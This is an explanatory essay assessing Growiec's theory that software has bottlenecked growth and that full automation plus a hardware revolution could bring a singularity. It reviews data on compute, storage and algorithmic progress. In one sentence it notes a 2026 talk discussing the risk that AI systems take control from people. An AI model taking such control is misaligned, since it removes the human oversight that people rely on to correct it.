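# Software as the bottleneck of economic growth, and the prospect of a hardware revolution or a technological singularity

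## What does the argument claim?

World output doubles every 20 to 30 years, while the volume of data, the processing power of computers and the bandwidth between them double every two to three years. Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka (2024) compare these rates in *Hardware and Software*, a working paper from the American research institute Brookings, and ask how such fast digital growth could affect the growth of world output.

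The argument comes chiefly from Jakub Growiec, an economist at the SGH Warsaw School of Economics. It holds that producing anything takes physical action and instructions for that action, and that whichever is scarcer limits growth. Since the Industrial Revolution, instructions have been scarcer because only human minds could supply them, though computers now supply some too. If computers come to supply all of them, the machines that run the programs become the limit, and the economy might grow about ten times as fast as it does now. A further breakthrough in energy or computing machines might then bring a technological singularity, a break after which growth is far faster.

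Growiec calls the physical side of production "hardware" and the instructions that direct it "software", using both words more broadly than in ordinary speech. Software includes human thinking, so a surgeon's judgement, a farmer's knowledge of when to sow and a spreadsheet all count. For most of the past two centuries, the claim that software limits growth is therefore mainly a claim about human thinking.

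### Growth rates and doubling times

Gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of output, is the value of everything an economy produces in a year, minus the materials used up in production. Economists adjust it for price changes before comparing years. The doubling time is how long a quantity takes to double at its current growth rate. For a yearly growth rate g, it equals ln 2 / ln(1 + g), where ln is the natural logarithm. This gives 70 years at 1% a year, about 23 years at 3%, and about two years and eight months at 30%. By the same formula, a doubling time of 20 to 30 years corresponds to growth of 2.3% to 3.5% a year, and a doubling time of two to three years corresponds to 26% to 41%.

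Small differences in growth rates compound into large differences in size. If an economy and a stock of computing power both start at one unit, and the economy grows by 3% a year while the computing power grows by 30%, then after 23 years the economy will be about 2 units and the computing power about 417.

Nothing about output follows from this gap alone. A phone that stores a thousand times more photographs does not help a bakery bake a thousand times more bread. Growiec therefore needs to explain how fast digital growth would lead to fast economic growth.

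### The premises in order

1. Output needs both hardware, which performs physical action, and software, which supplies the instructions.
2. Hardware and software are complements: a glut of one achieves little without more of the other.
3. In the industrial age machines multiplied hardware, while human thought remained the only software. Thought became the scarce input.
4. Digital software, the part of software that runs on computers, now grows much faster than output.
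5. If digital software can replace human thought in every essential task, software stops being scarce. Hardware becomes the limit, and in particular compute, meaning programmable machines and the amount of calculation they can perform.
6. A further breakthrough could then raise growth again. The candidates are a hardware revolution, which would remove the shortage of compute, and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do the full range of human cognitive work.

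The argument starts from a premise that is close to a definition. Growiec and colleagues take from physics the idea that physical action uses energy, and that useful action does not happen by chance, so something must direct it. Hardware performs the action and covers human muscle, engines, lathes and the physical side of computers. Software directs it and covers skills, technical knowledge and programs, including AI. A bricklayer's arms are hardware and her knowledge of how to lay a straight course is software, so a worker contributes both, as does a computer. Textbook growth theory uses an older division between capital (machines and buildings) and labour, each of which can include both hardware and software.

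Inventions can count as either hardware or software. A new lorry that carries a heavier load on the same fuel counts as more hardware. A more precise tool or a better organized production line counts as better software, because it improves the direction of the action. The basic version of the theory leaves out raw materials, energy supplies and data sets. Growiec and colleagues assume that all of these are cheap and plentiful enough never to hold production back, and they leave relaxing that assumption to later research. This simplification is awkward for a theory whose last step may depend on finding a new source of energy.

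### Complements, substitutes and bottlenecks

Two inputs are substitutes if one can readily do the other's job, as an excavator can do the job of men with spades. They are complements if they have to be used together, like a recipe and an oven. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1%.

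Suppose machine-hours become 10% cheaper relative to hours of manual digging. If the elasticity of substitution is 2, firms raise the ratio of machine-hours to manual hours by about 20%, and machines take a larger share of total spending. If it is 0.5, the ratio rises by only about 5%, and machines' share of spending falls. Economists call inputs substitutes when the elasticity is above one and complements when it is below one. When inputs are complements, the scarcer one receives a growing share of income. Growiec's (2025) lecture slides, *Hardware, Software, and the Future of Economic Growth*, use this rule to trace where income has gone in each era.

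A bottleneck is an input whose scarcity limits output when more of the other inputs would add little. In an invented economy, for example, output equals 2 divided by the sum of 1/hardware and 1/software, a formula with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. One unit of each input yields one unit of output. Raising software to 10 increases output to 1.82, and raising it to 1,000 increases output to 1.998, but output can't exceed 2 however much software is added. Adding one unit of hardware at that point almost doubles output, to 3.99, so hardware is the bottleneck.

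Growiec and colleagues put the elasticity of substitution between hardware and software below one. They allow some substitution, since a producer can sometimes make up for poor instructions with more hardware, or for less hardware with better instructions. Within each category, they expect inputs to be much easier to substitute. Muscles and engines can replace each other because both can move the same load. A human brain and a program can also replace each other in any single task, provided that both deliver the same instructions.

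### Mechanization, automation and the moving limit

Growiec distinguishes between two terms that overlap in everyday English. Mechanization replaces human physical labour with machines, such as a steam hammer. Automation replaces human cognitive work with digital software, such as a program that approves loans without asking a clerk. Growiec and colleagues date large-scale mechanization from about 1800 and automation, apart from a few forerunners, from about 1980.

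In farming societies the bottleneck was hardware, in the form of muscle and land, and better knowledge could raise output per worker only so far. Engines removed that limit. As machines accumulated, people who could design, direct and repair them became the scarce input, and Growiec and colleagues link the long rise in wages and in the returns to schooling to this shift. They argue that the Industrial Revolution shows what happens when machines replace muscle but offers little evidence about what happens when they replace thought. Many people find it reassuring about jobs because other work replaced the work that machines took over, but that new work was largely cognitive.

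People can copy digital software at almost no cost, so its supply can grow as fast as the supply of machines that run it. This difference from human thought, which is limited to one brain per person, is economically decisive. But rapid growth in digital software is not enough by itself to end the scarcity of thought, and the argument's main condition is about what else is needed.

If a job takes nine hours of calculation and one hour of human judgement, a computer that does the calculation instantly makes the job ten times faster. A better computer can't speed it up any further, because the hour of judgement remains. The program is a substitute for a person in the calculation, but the two are complements in the job as a whole. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls steps that hold back the whole job in this way weak links. In his example, computers invert matrices very quickly,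 but humans still decide which matrix to invert. He argues that growth won't speed up until the vast majority of the weak links are gone.

The effect of more compute therefore depends on whether automation is partial, leaving at least one essential cognitive task to people, or full, leaving none. Under partial automation, human thought remains the bottleneck however much compute the world builds. Under full automation, output growth eventually follows compute growth, which is how Growiec and colleagues get their tenfold acceleration. They think full automation is quite likely and treat it as their baseline. A year earlier, in *Industry 4.0?*, Growiec (2023) was more cautious, writing that nobody yet knows whether machines will be able to take over all essential tasks. That is the safer statement, because the framework can be used to work out what follows from full automation but not to show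 that it will happen.

Restrepo (2025), an economist at Yale, makes this part of the argument without Growiec's vocabulary. He divides work into bottleneck tasks, which are essential to growth, and supplementary tasks, which are not. He assumes AGI from the start and finds that the economy automates all the bottleneck work and then grows with compute, even if people continue to do some supplementary work.

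The sixth premise is the most speculative. Once compute is scarce, anyone who relieves the scarcity stands to gain a great deal, so money and research should flow towards new energy sources and new kinds of computing machine. That incentive does not guarantee a discovery, and Growiec and colleagues concede that their framework does not explain why technological revolutions occur. They suggest only that an imbalance between the supplies of hardware and software increases demand for one. They add that their theory requires the new machines to be programmable, because otherwise AI could not spread onto them and software would become the bottleneck again.

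### How the argument developed

The argument goes back to an April 2018 working paper, *The Digital Era, Viewed From a Perspective of Millennia of Economic Growth* (Growiec, 2018). The paper divides human history into four eras: hunter-gatherer, agricultural, industrial and digital. Each new era opens a previously inactive dimension of development, and growth accelerates from one era to the next. Hardware and software are the two key inputs only in the digital era, and skilled human labour is still treated as separate from software, which can replace it.

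A year later, Growiec (2019) reclassified human cognitive work as software in *The Hardware-Software Model*. This widened the theory considerably. Under this definition, software existed long before computers, so a single framework can cover a medieval farm, a steam mill and a data centre.

The scheme then became part of *Accelerating Economic Growth*, a book on 200,000 years of technological progress. Its fourth chapter, *Hardware and Software* (Growiec, 2022), introduces the two inputs. Its eighth, *Accelerating Growth in the Future* (Growiec, 2022), places the coming decades between two extremes, secular stagnation (a lasting slowdown) and technological singularity. Based on past trends, Growiec thinks world GDP growth will probably slow once population stops growing. He thinks digital growth will likely continue and might produce either a revolution in energy and hardware or AGI. He gives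 a long stagnation or decline a low but not negligible probability. AGI, if it came, would "almost certainly" mean the singularity.

The 2024 Brookings paper, which grew out of a working paper by the same team (Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka, 2023), adds two scenarios between the two extremes, balanced growth at about today's pace and accelerated growth. In this version, AI that can do every essential task brings only accelerated growth, and the singularity also requires a hardware revolution. These two events were alternatives in 2022 but are now successive stages. The claim that AGI would bring the singularity and the claim that it would only multiply growth by ten therefore come from different versions of the same theory.

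Growiec still presents the framework, but he is now more pessimistic. In *The Hardware-Software Framework*, an online summary of the Brookings paper, he writes that the coming growth will most likely no longer benefit humanity. In a February 2026 seminar talk, *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Growiec (2026) discusses both AI's growth potential and the risk that AI systems take control from people.

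### Three meanings of "singularity"

Some of the difference between the 2022 and 2024 versions may come from different meanings of "singularity". Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* lists nine meanings, three of which are relevant here.

One meaning of "singularity" is a jump to a faster but steady growth rate. Growiec and colleagues used the word this way in 2024, borrowing the economist Robin Hanson's description of growth "with a doubling time measured in days, not years". An economy that doubled every ten days would become nearly a hundred billion times larger within a year, but its percentage growth rate would stay the same and its size would be finite on every date.

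In explosive growth, unlike steady growth, the percentage rate itself keeps rising, so that a simple model reaches infinity at a finite date. Slate Star Codex's blog essay *1960* (2019) gives an invented example. A population stands at 100 million in the year 1, 200 million in 1000, 400 million in 1500, 800 million in 1750 and 1,600 million in 1875. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Since 1,000 + 500 + 250 + 125 and so on never adds up to more than 2,000 years, infinitely many doublings fit in before about the year 2000. A comment in the online discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity* gives the general condition, taking the growth rate to be proportional to output raised to some power B. If B is zero, growth is steady. If B is above zero, the rate rises with output and the model reaches infinity at a finite date. Few people, if any, believe that growth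 would actually become infinite. Sandberg cites the view that such a result foreshadows an abrupt change of regime, at which point the equation stops applying.

The oldest use of the term dates from 1958, when the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with his colleague John von Neumann about ever faster technical progress, which seemed to be approaching a singularity "beyond which human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". This description doesn't specify a growth rate. The writer Vernor Vinge, whose 1993 essay Sandberg credits with coining "technological singularity", turned it into a claim about knowledge, though he also used the term in other ways. He claimed that past a certain point, rapid change or superhuman intelligence makes the future impossible for us to predict. GDP statistics could confirm a jump in growth, and could at least show a growth rate that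 keeps rising, but they could not establish whether that point had been passed, which might happen in an economy growing at 3% a year.

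## How fast do computation and data grow compared with world output?

Computation and data have grown much faster than world output on every available measure. But doubling "every two to three years" is a loose average of quite different rates. Between 1986 and 2007, the world's general-purpose computing capacity doubled about every year and a half, while its stock of stored information took more than three years to double. Computing capacity for AI has since doubled in less than a year.

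### Counting the world's devices

Most of the growth rates that Growiec and colleagues quote come from *The World’s Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information* (Hilbert and López, 2011). Hilbert and López estimate that between 1986 and 2007 general-purpose computing capacity grew by 58% a year, two-way telecommunication by 28% and stored information by 23%. One-way broadcasting, which Growiec and colleagues leave out, grew by 6% a year.

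The method multiplies the number of devices by the capacity of each. The inventory covers 60 kinds of technology, from newsprint and vinyl records to mobile phones and supercomputers, and draws on more than 1,100 sources. *How to Measure the World’s Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute* (Hilbert and López, 2012) gives slightly revised growth rates of 61% for computing and 25% for storage. The computing rate covers only general-purpose computing, and this restriction matters more than the revision.

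A general-purpose computer is one whose user decides what it does. Personal computers, servers, phones, game consoles and pocket calculators all qualify. Chips built into a device for one job do not, such as the controller in a microwave oven or the graphics processor that draws the picture on a screen. Hilbert and López also counted the main kinds of single-purpose chip, whose capacity grew by 86% a year. Both kinds together went from 730 trillion instructions per second in 1986 to 196 million trillion in 2007, or about 81% growth a year. The 58% growth rate covers only general-purpose machines, whose share of the world's computing capacity fell from 41% to 3% over the same period.

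That narrow figure still suits Growiec's theory better than the broad one, because he defines compute as programmable. But graphics processors, which held most of the single-purpose capacity in 2007, are now programmable and do much of the world's AI calculation. A count that left them out would miss the machines that matter most to the argument.

Storage and communication needed a different unit. The same disk holds more film if a program first compresses the film into a smaller file, so counting disk space alone would understate the growth in how much people can store. In the second part of their article, Hilbert and López (2012) explain that they convert all data to the size it would have under the best compression available in 2007. Uncompressed video from 1986 took up about 60 times as much space as it would with that compression, so they count a megabyte of it as about one-sixtieth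 of a megabyte.

This correction is sensible, but it mixes Growiec's two categories, hardware (the disk) and software (the compression program). Better compression alone let the same telecommunication equipment carry roughly three times as much information in 2007 as in 1986. Without it, the 28% annual growth would have been about 21%.

Statistics on compression are also scarce and unreliable, so Hilbert and López made estimates for only four years: 1986, 1993, 2000 and 2007. The annual rates are averages between those years and could not reveal a slowdown that lasted two or three years.

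### The falling cost of a computation

William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, measures the price of computation instead of its quantity. His paper *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017) reports that the cost of a standard computation, adjusted for inflation, fell by an average of 53% a year from 1940 to 2014. Growiec and colleagues repeat the figure without saying how the percentage is calculated, which makes a large difference when the decline is this fast.

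Economists often use logarithmic growth rates, which treat change as continuous. These are almost the same as ordinary rates at 2% or 3% a year, but the two differ widely when change is fast. A cost that halves in a year falls by 50% at the ordinary rate and 69% at the logarithmic rate. If Nordhaus's 53% is an ordinary rate, the cost of a computation halved every 11 months. If it is logarithmic, the ordinary decline was 41% a year and the cost halved about every 16 months.

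The 53% annual decline in the cost of computation is almost certainly a logarithmic rate. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus 2007), which began the series, states in a footnote that all growth rates are logarithmic. The footnote isn't fully reliable, because the 87% a year that the article gives for supercomputers is an ordinary rate. The figures by decade are better evidence. An ordinary decline of 53% a year equals a logarithmic decline of 76%, but the fastest decline in any decade of the 2007 series was 74%, from 1985 to 1995. Unless something extraordinary happened between 2006 and 2014, the average can't have been higher than that. A logarithmic decline of 53% means that a dollar bought about 70% more computation each year.

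The series covers 253 devices. Nordhaus set the speed of a person calculating by hand at one, which is about the speed of someone who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply two in 80 seconds. For each machine, he divided the cost, including an annual charge for the purchase price and estimated running costs, by its speed on standard tasks. Early adding machines could only add, while modern tests include chess, weather models and image recognition, so he had to link several tests into one series.

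A chained index like this can drift over a century. To check it, Nordhaus had an ordinary Dell computer perform 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions. By this direct test, the computer was 470 billion times as powerful as a person with a pencil. The chained index gave 410 billion, which is close for so long a period.

The choice of test matters more over short periods. Nordhaus compared two commercial tests on the same 30 personal computers, using results from December 1998 to November 1999. Performance per dollar improved by 38% a year on one test and 24% a year on the other, and he could not find out why they differed. None of the tests weights its tasks by economic importance.

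Official statistics show a much slower fall in computer prices. The United States price index for personal computers and workstations fell by 31% a year relative to general prices between 1993 and 2004, while Nordhaus's cost of computation fell by 58% a year between 1990 and 2002. One reason is that official statisticians priced features such as memory and clock speed rather than performance on tasks. Another is that people buy computers for more than calculation. In late 2005 the processor in an $809 Dell cost $218, and much of the rest paid for drives, ports and the box. But Nordhaus's example suggests the second reason explains little, because leaving out the extra features would change a 45% annual decline to 48%.

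Nordhaus's series also fits badly with the inventory of devices. His rates by decade imply that the cost of a computation fell by almost half each year between 1986 and 2007. If capacity grew by 58% a year over the same period, the replacement cost of all the world's general-purpose computers fell by about 19% a year. By 2007 the whole stock would have been worth about 1% of its 1986 value, which can't be right, because the world had far more computers. The mismatch is probably partly because Hilbert and López count instructions per second, including those of pocket calculators, while Nordhaus measures performance on demanding tasks. The two series measure different quantities, so neither rate is *the* growth rate of computing.

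### Rates and doubling times

The table converts the main rates into doubling times and shows the total growth each would produce over 21 years, the period the inventory covers. It gives Nordhaus's rate as the ordinary yearly growth in computation per dollar.

| Quantity | Years measured | Growth per year | Doubling time | Growth over 21 years at this rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation per dollar | 1940–2014 | 70% | 1.3 years | 68,000-fold |
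| General-purpose computing capacity | 1986–2007 | 58% | 1.5 years | 15,000-fold |
| Two-way telecommunication | 1986–2007 | 28% | 2.8 years | 180-fold |
| Stored information | 1986–2007 | 23% | 3.3 years | 77-fold |
| Broadcasting | 1986–2007 | 6% | 12 years | 3.4-fold |
| World output, for comparison | assumed rate | 3% | 23 years | 1.9-fold |

A quantity that doubles every two years grows about 1,450-fold in 21 years, and one that doubles every three years grows 128-fold. Computing capacity grew by ten times the first figure, and stored information by less than the second. Only telecommunication doubled every two to three years.

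Compute is the most important series for Growiec's argument because output growth would eventually follow it under full automation. Growiec and colleagues put its growth at 20% to 30% a year, which implies a doubling time of 2.6 to 3.8 years. This is about half the 58% rate in the inventory they cite, or less. The tenfold acceleration they predict is the increase in output growth from about 3% to about 30% a year. The same reasoning with 58% would give an acceleration of nearly twentyfold, so the prediction depends a good deal on the choice of series.

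The growth rate of world output is less controversial, though it also depends on method, because statisticians have to add up the output of countries that use different currencies. Converting at market exchange rates gives rich countries more weight. Adjusting for what money buys locally gives more weight to countries such as China and India, which have grown faster, and so produces a higher world growth rate. With this adjustment, the International Monetary Fund puts average growth from 2000 to 2019 at 3.7% a year, a doubling time of 19 years. The range of 20 to 30 years that Growiec and colleagues use is reasonable.

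Hilbert and López conclude that general-purpose computing grew 10 times as fast as the world economy and storage four times as fast. They assume that world output grew 6% a year, which is far too high to be growth after inflation. They don't say how they measured it, but it is probably growth in current dollars. If output grew 3% a year, both multiples would double.

### The shift from paper to digital storage

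Growiec and colleagues also cite Gillings, Hilbert and Kemp (2016), who, in *Information in the Biosphere*, put the digital share of the world's information at less than 1% in the mid-1980s and more than 99% by the time they wrote. According to *Digital technology and social change*, the share passed 99% in 2012.

These figures don't independently confirm the inventory. Martin Hilbert co-wrote both the inventory and the 2016 article, and the article marks its 99% as an extrapolation from the earlier work. Hilbert and López last measured the digital share of stored information in 2007, when it was 94%. A rise to 99% in the following years is plausible.

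"Digital growth" is also ambiguous because the digital share changed. From 1986 to 2007, total stored information, including paper, film and vinyl, grew by roughly a quarter each year. The digital part rose from less than 1% of the total to 94%, so it grew by at least 55% a year. Much of this was conversion, as when a family replaced its video cassettes with discs. Once nearly everything has been converted, digital storage can't keep growing faster than storage as a whole.

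Gillings and colleagues say that digital storage doubled about every 2.5 years over three decades and reached about 5 zettabytes in 2014. A zettabyte is a billion terabytes, and laptop disks commonly hold one terabyte. The two claims are inconsistent if total storage in 2007 was 0.29 zettabytes, as the inventory estimates. Doubling every 2.5 years would bring that to about 2 zettabytes by 2014, and even 38% a year, the highest rate that Gillings and colleagues mention, would bring it to less than 3. Reaching 5 would have taken growth of about 50% a year, so the doubling time looks more trustworthy than the total.

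### AI computing, data and traffic since 2019

The figures for recent years are more fragmentary, and none of them extends the full inventory of devices. The best ones cover AI. Growiec and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used to train leading AI models doubles roughly every six months, or quadruples each year. This rate is for individual training runs, and a company can give a run a larger share of the chips it already owns, so training compute can grow faster than the stock of machines for a while.

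In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz and colleagues (2025) collected data on 500 large AI computing clusters from 2019 to 2025. They found that the performance of the leading clusters doubled every nine months, which is growth of about 150% a year. About half of this growth came from better chips and the other half from putting more chips in each cluster. The largest cluster in March 2025, the AI company xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 AI chips. The cost of the leading clusters and the power they needed both doubled every year. The growth in performance therefore came partly from higher spending, which cannot double every year for long in an economy that grows by 3%.

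The world's total AI computing power has also grown quickly, although the largest clusters could grow without such an increase by drawing chips away from smaller ones. The research organisation Epoch AI (2026) estimates that the combined computing power of the world's AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. The estimate covers AI chips from all the major designers, but not the processors in phones and ordinary computers. Like digital storage in the 1980s, AI computing started as a small part of a much larger stock, so its growth rate overstates the growth of computing as a whole.

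Even so, the 20% to 30% that Growiec and colleagues assume for compute looks low for the present, given these rates. It might be a fair guess for the long run, once AI chips make up most of the world's computing and spending on them can no longer outgrow the economy, but the recent data alone don't support that forecast.

Data volumes are harder to measure, and the best-known figures come from the computer industry. The market research firm IDC forecast in a 2018 report sponsored by the disk manufacturer Seagate that the world would create 175 zettabytes of data in 2025. IDC counts data that is created, captured or copied, including films that viewers stream but don't save. In 2021 the firm put the total for 2020 at 64.2 zettabytes and estimated that less than 2% of it was still stored the following year. It put the world's storage capacity in 2020 at 6.7 zettabytes, about a tenth of the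 data created that year.

The 175 zettabytes should be treated with caution, because a company that sells disks benefits when its customers expect rapid growth in data. A bigger problem is that "data created" includes every copy and every stream, so a switch to sharper video can increase the total enormously without anyone learning or recording anything new. The storage estimate is more useful. Compared with the inventory's figure for 2007, it implies growth of about 27% a year, close to the rate before 2007. The two sources count differently, so the agreement is only rough.

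Internet traffic now seems to grow more slowly than telecommunication did in the inventory. Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, reported traffic growth of 17% in 2024 and 19% in 2025, which implies a doubling time of about four years. Cloudflare measures only the traffic that passes through its own network, and its customers may not be typical. But if its figures are roughly right, the growth rates of the digital series have moved further apart since 2007. AI computing now doubles in months, so averaging its growth rate with that of traffic would be misleading.

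### Capacity, use and value

Another difficulty is that some of these series measure capacity and others measure actual use. López and Hilbert (2012), in *Methodological and Statistical Background on The World’s Technological Capacity*, explain that they counted the bits that networks actually carried, but the maximum that computers could calculate and disks could hold. There were no reliable figures on how full the world's disks were.

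Capacity can far exceed use. If every internet subscription in 2007 had run at its advertised speed all year, the network would have had to carry 13.6 zettabytes. The main lines carried about 0.07 zettabytes, or half of one percent of that. A laptop that is idle for most of the day also leaves most of its capacity unused. Capacity and use grow at the same rate only if the idle share stays the same. Chips in a busy data centre work for far more of the day than the processor in a phone, so a shift towards data centres could make computing in use grow faster than capacity.

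World output, by contrast, counts only what people produce, so a factory that stands idle all year adds nothing to GDP. Computing capacity is closer to a stock of machinery than to a flow of goods, so it is more natural to compare it with the world's capital stock. Growiec and colleagues say that digital quantities grow about ten times as fast as either GDP or the capital stock.

The number of bits is also a poor measure of value, and therefore a poor proxy for software in a theory where software means useful instructions. A short program that schedules a port's cranes may be worth more than a warehouse of security footage. Broadcasting, mostly television, accounted for over 90% of all the information that the world's technologies communicated in 2007, while two-way telecommunication, such as phone calls and email, accounted for less than 3%. The inventory also counts copies as well as originals,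 so a song on a million phones counts a million times, though the extra copies add nothing to what humanity knows.

Measures of computation and data differ from GDP most fundamentally in how they add things up. GDP weights each good by its price, because tonnes of steel can't be added to haircuts. Suppose an economy spends 1% of its money on computation and 99% on everything else. If computation grows by 58% in a year and everything else by 2%, output grows by about 2.6%. Computation adds just over half a percentage point because it is a small share of spending. If its price then falls faster than its quantity rises, that share shrinks, and so does its contribution to growth.

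The "58% a year" figure is therefore growth in the physical quantity of one product, while "3% a year" is growth in the price-weighted total of all products. Many single products have grown faster than the economy for decades when measured by physical quantity.

### A system of data accounts

Growiec is aware that the evidence of much faster digital growth is thin. In his 2022 chapter on future growth, he describes it as "highly suggestive", which is about right, and calls for "a global system of data accounts" to understand the digital era and guide policy. The proposal is named after the national accounts, whose common definitions let statisticians in different countries measure GDP in the same way. Digital quantities have no common definitions of this kind. The most careful worldwide inventory ends in 2007, and the newer figures come from separate groups that count different things.

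To be useful for his theory, such accounts would need to separate programmable machines from single-purpose chips, capacity from use, and originals from copies. They would also need to record improvements in programs separately from improvements in machines, because the existing inventory combines the two when it counts compressed bits. Much of this information belongs to private companies, which have little reason to reveal how busy their data centres are.

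Official statisticians have begun to measure data by its monetary value. The 2025 revision of the international rules for national accounts treats data as an asset that businesses produce, like a building or a computer program. A Eurostat-IMF task team has written a handbook on how to estimate the value of data. Since most firms never sell their data, statisticians will usually have to value it by what it cost to produce.

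This will make data comparable with the rest of GDP, but it won't supply the physical series that Growiec needs. If a firm collects twice as much data next year at the same cost, its data will have the same value in the accounts even though the number of bits has doubled.

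## How fast does software itself improve?

Counts of chips and bits leave out the quality of the programs that run on the chips. Software improves when programs reach the same result with less compute, and when people make more software that others find useful. Recent estimates of the yearly fall in the compute needed to train AI to a given result range from about a third to more than 90%. The supply of finished, widely used software has grown far more slowly, even now that AI writes much of the code.

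### Efficiency outside AI

Researchers measure software efficiency by tracking how much compute programs need to reach a fixed result. Suppose the best program of 2015 took 100 hours to plan an airline's flights, and the best program of 2020 took 25 hours to produce an equally good plan on the same computer. Efficiency has quadrupled in five years, entirely because of better software.

In 2020 Fichte, Hecher and Szeider applied this idea to SAT solvers, programs that work out whether a list of logical conditions can all be true at once. They ran solvers from 2019 on computers from about 1999, and solvers from the early 2000s on computers from 2019. Both pairings solved a similar number of problems, so roughly twenty years of better programs had improved performance about as much as twenty years of better machines.

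*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) reviews this experiment and several others. One concerns linear programming, which finds the best plan that meets a set of constraints. Between about 2001 and 2020, better algorithms alone made solving these problems 9 times as fast, a gain of about 12% a year. For a harder version, in which some quantities must be whole numbers, the gain was 50-fold, or about 23% a year.

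Katja Grace had come to a similar view in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American AI safety organisation. She estimated that in fields such as chess, factoring and logic problems, better algorithms had contributed 50% to 100% as much improvement as better computers.

The average rate of improvement hides large differences between algorithms. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) found that many of the more than 100 algorithm families they studied had hardly improved. For problems with a million items, between 30% and 43% of the algorithms had improved faster than computers. In the 1970s researchers discovered 23 new families and improved 34% of the existing ones. Both figures fell in later decades, perhaps because some algorithms had already reached their theoretical limit.

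### Training AI with less compute

In AI, the fixed result is usually a test score, and the compute is what developers use for training, the process that fits a model to data. In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown rebuilt 15 published image-recognition models and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the leading model of 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019. Efficiency had therefore doubled about every 16 months.

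Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that such results depend heavily on the choice of target. An old design reaches an easy target with a little extra compute, so the new design looks only slightly better. The old design might need almost unlimited compute to reach a hard target, which makes the measured gain enormous.

Ho and colleagues therefore fitted one equation to more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. They started from a known regularity:

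loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next word of a text. N is the number of adjustable values in the model, D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues let N and D each grow by a fixed percentage a year, so a model from 2020 performs as if it were larger and trained on more text than a 2015 model of the same true size. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the growth in efficiency is the sum of the two growth rates.

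By this method, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold gain each year, close to the recent growth rate of the world's AI computing power. But larger training runs improved the models more than better algorithms did.

A later estimate is about twice as high. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 1,324 scores from 38 tests to place 179 models on one scale of capability. Meta's Llama models come in families that share a training recipe and differ in size. Within a family, capability rose by an average of 0.168 points whenever compute grew by a factor of e (about 2.7). Among leading models, the part of capability that compute doesn't explain rose by 0.297 points a year. To get the same rise from compute alone, a developer would need about six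 times as much compute (e^(0.297/0.168)).

Most of the uncertainty comes from the 0.168, which is an average of only three model families. The Llama 2 family alone would give a fourfold yearly gain, and Llama 3.1 alone would give a twentyfold one. The full range runs from no gain to a 50-fold gain.

The highest of these estimates comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), covering 2023 to 2025. For each level of capability, Aaron Scher recorded the least compute any model had needed so far to reach it, and measured how fast that minimum fell. The median across levels was a 16-fold fall each year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold, but individual levels ranged from twofold to nearly 30,000-fold. Scher expected a 20-fold fall the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

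### Why the estimates differ

Scher's estimate is high partly because it measures how fast developers catch up with a model that already exists. They can use much less compute by training a small model on a large one's answers. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of the training compute. The 3% leaves out the compute used to train the larger model, so fast catch-up doesn't mean that anyone could have built the first model with so little compute. A reader commented on the full *Catch-up algorithmic progress* post that developers of newer models are more likely to have tuned them to the tests, which would also inflate the estimate.

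More seriously, an improvement may save more compute in a large training run than in a small one. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed the improvements from a small modern language model and measured how much more compute it then needed. Together, the improvements they tested made the model only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the standard design before 2017. Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. Even allowing for improvements they hadn't tested, Gundlach and colleagues could explain less than a 100-fold gain at small scale.

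They traced most of the missing gain to one design change, the switch from the LSTM to the transformer after 2017. The transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run. At a harder target, which took more compute to reach, the gap widened from 7.9-fold to 29-fold. Extrapolating to the training budgets of 2023, they estimated that the switch accounts for a gain of about 350-fold, and all the improvements together for 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year.

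That extrapolation is bold, because the training budgets of 2023 were more than 100,000 times larger than the largest LSTM run in the experiments. If the pattern holds, much of what looks like progress in software comes from the growth of compute and would stop if compute stopped growing. Training budgets have grown about fourfold a year, so even if nobody improves the design, a series of ever larger transformers gains about 63% in efficiency each year when measured against an LSTM, but nothing when measured against an ordinary transformer.

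Better data may explain much of the rest. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that most of the gain came from better training data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested a version of this claim by training small models on different combinations of published training recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains partly overlap, so the 2025 recipe with the 2025 data was only about 15 times as efficient as the 2019 pair, rather than the 44 times that multiplying the gains would give. That is an improvement of 57% a year.

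Patel and Han suspect that careful selection of text helps large models less than small ones. They point out that there is a limit to how much selection can improve a fixed stock of web pages. If data drives so much of the progress in AI, Growiec's assumption that data never limits production is harder to defend.

| Estimate | Period | What it tracks | Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed halves every |
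|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 2012–2019 | Image recognition | 1.7-fold | 16 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2012–2023 | Prediction of text | 2.8-fold | 8 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | To 2025 | Combined test scores | 6-fold | 5 months |
| MIRI | 2023–2025 | Catching up with earlier models | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 3 months |
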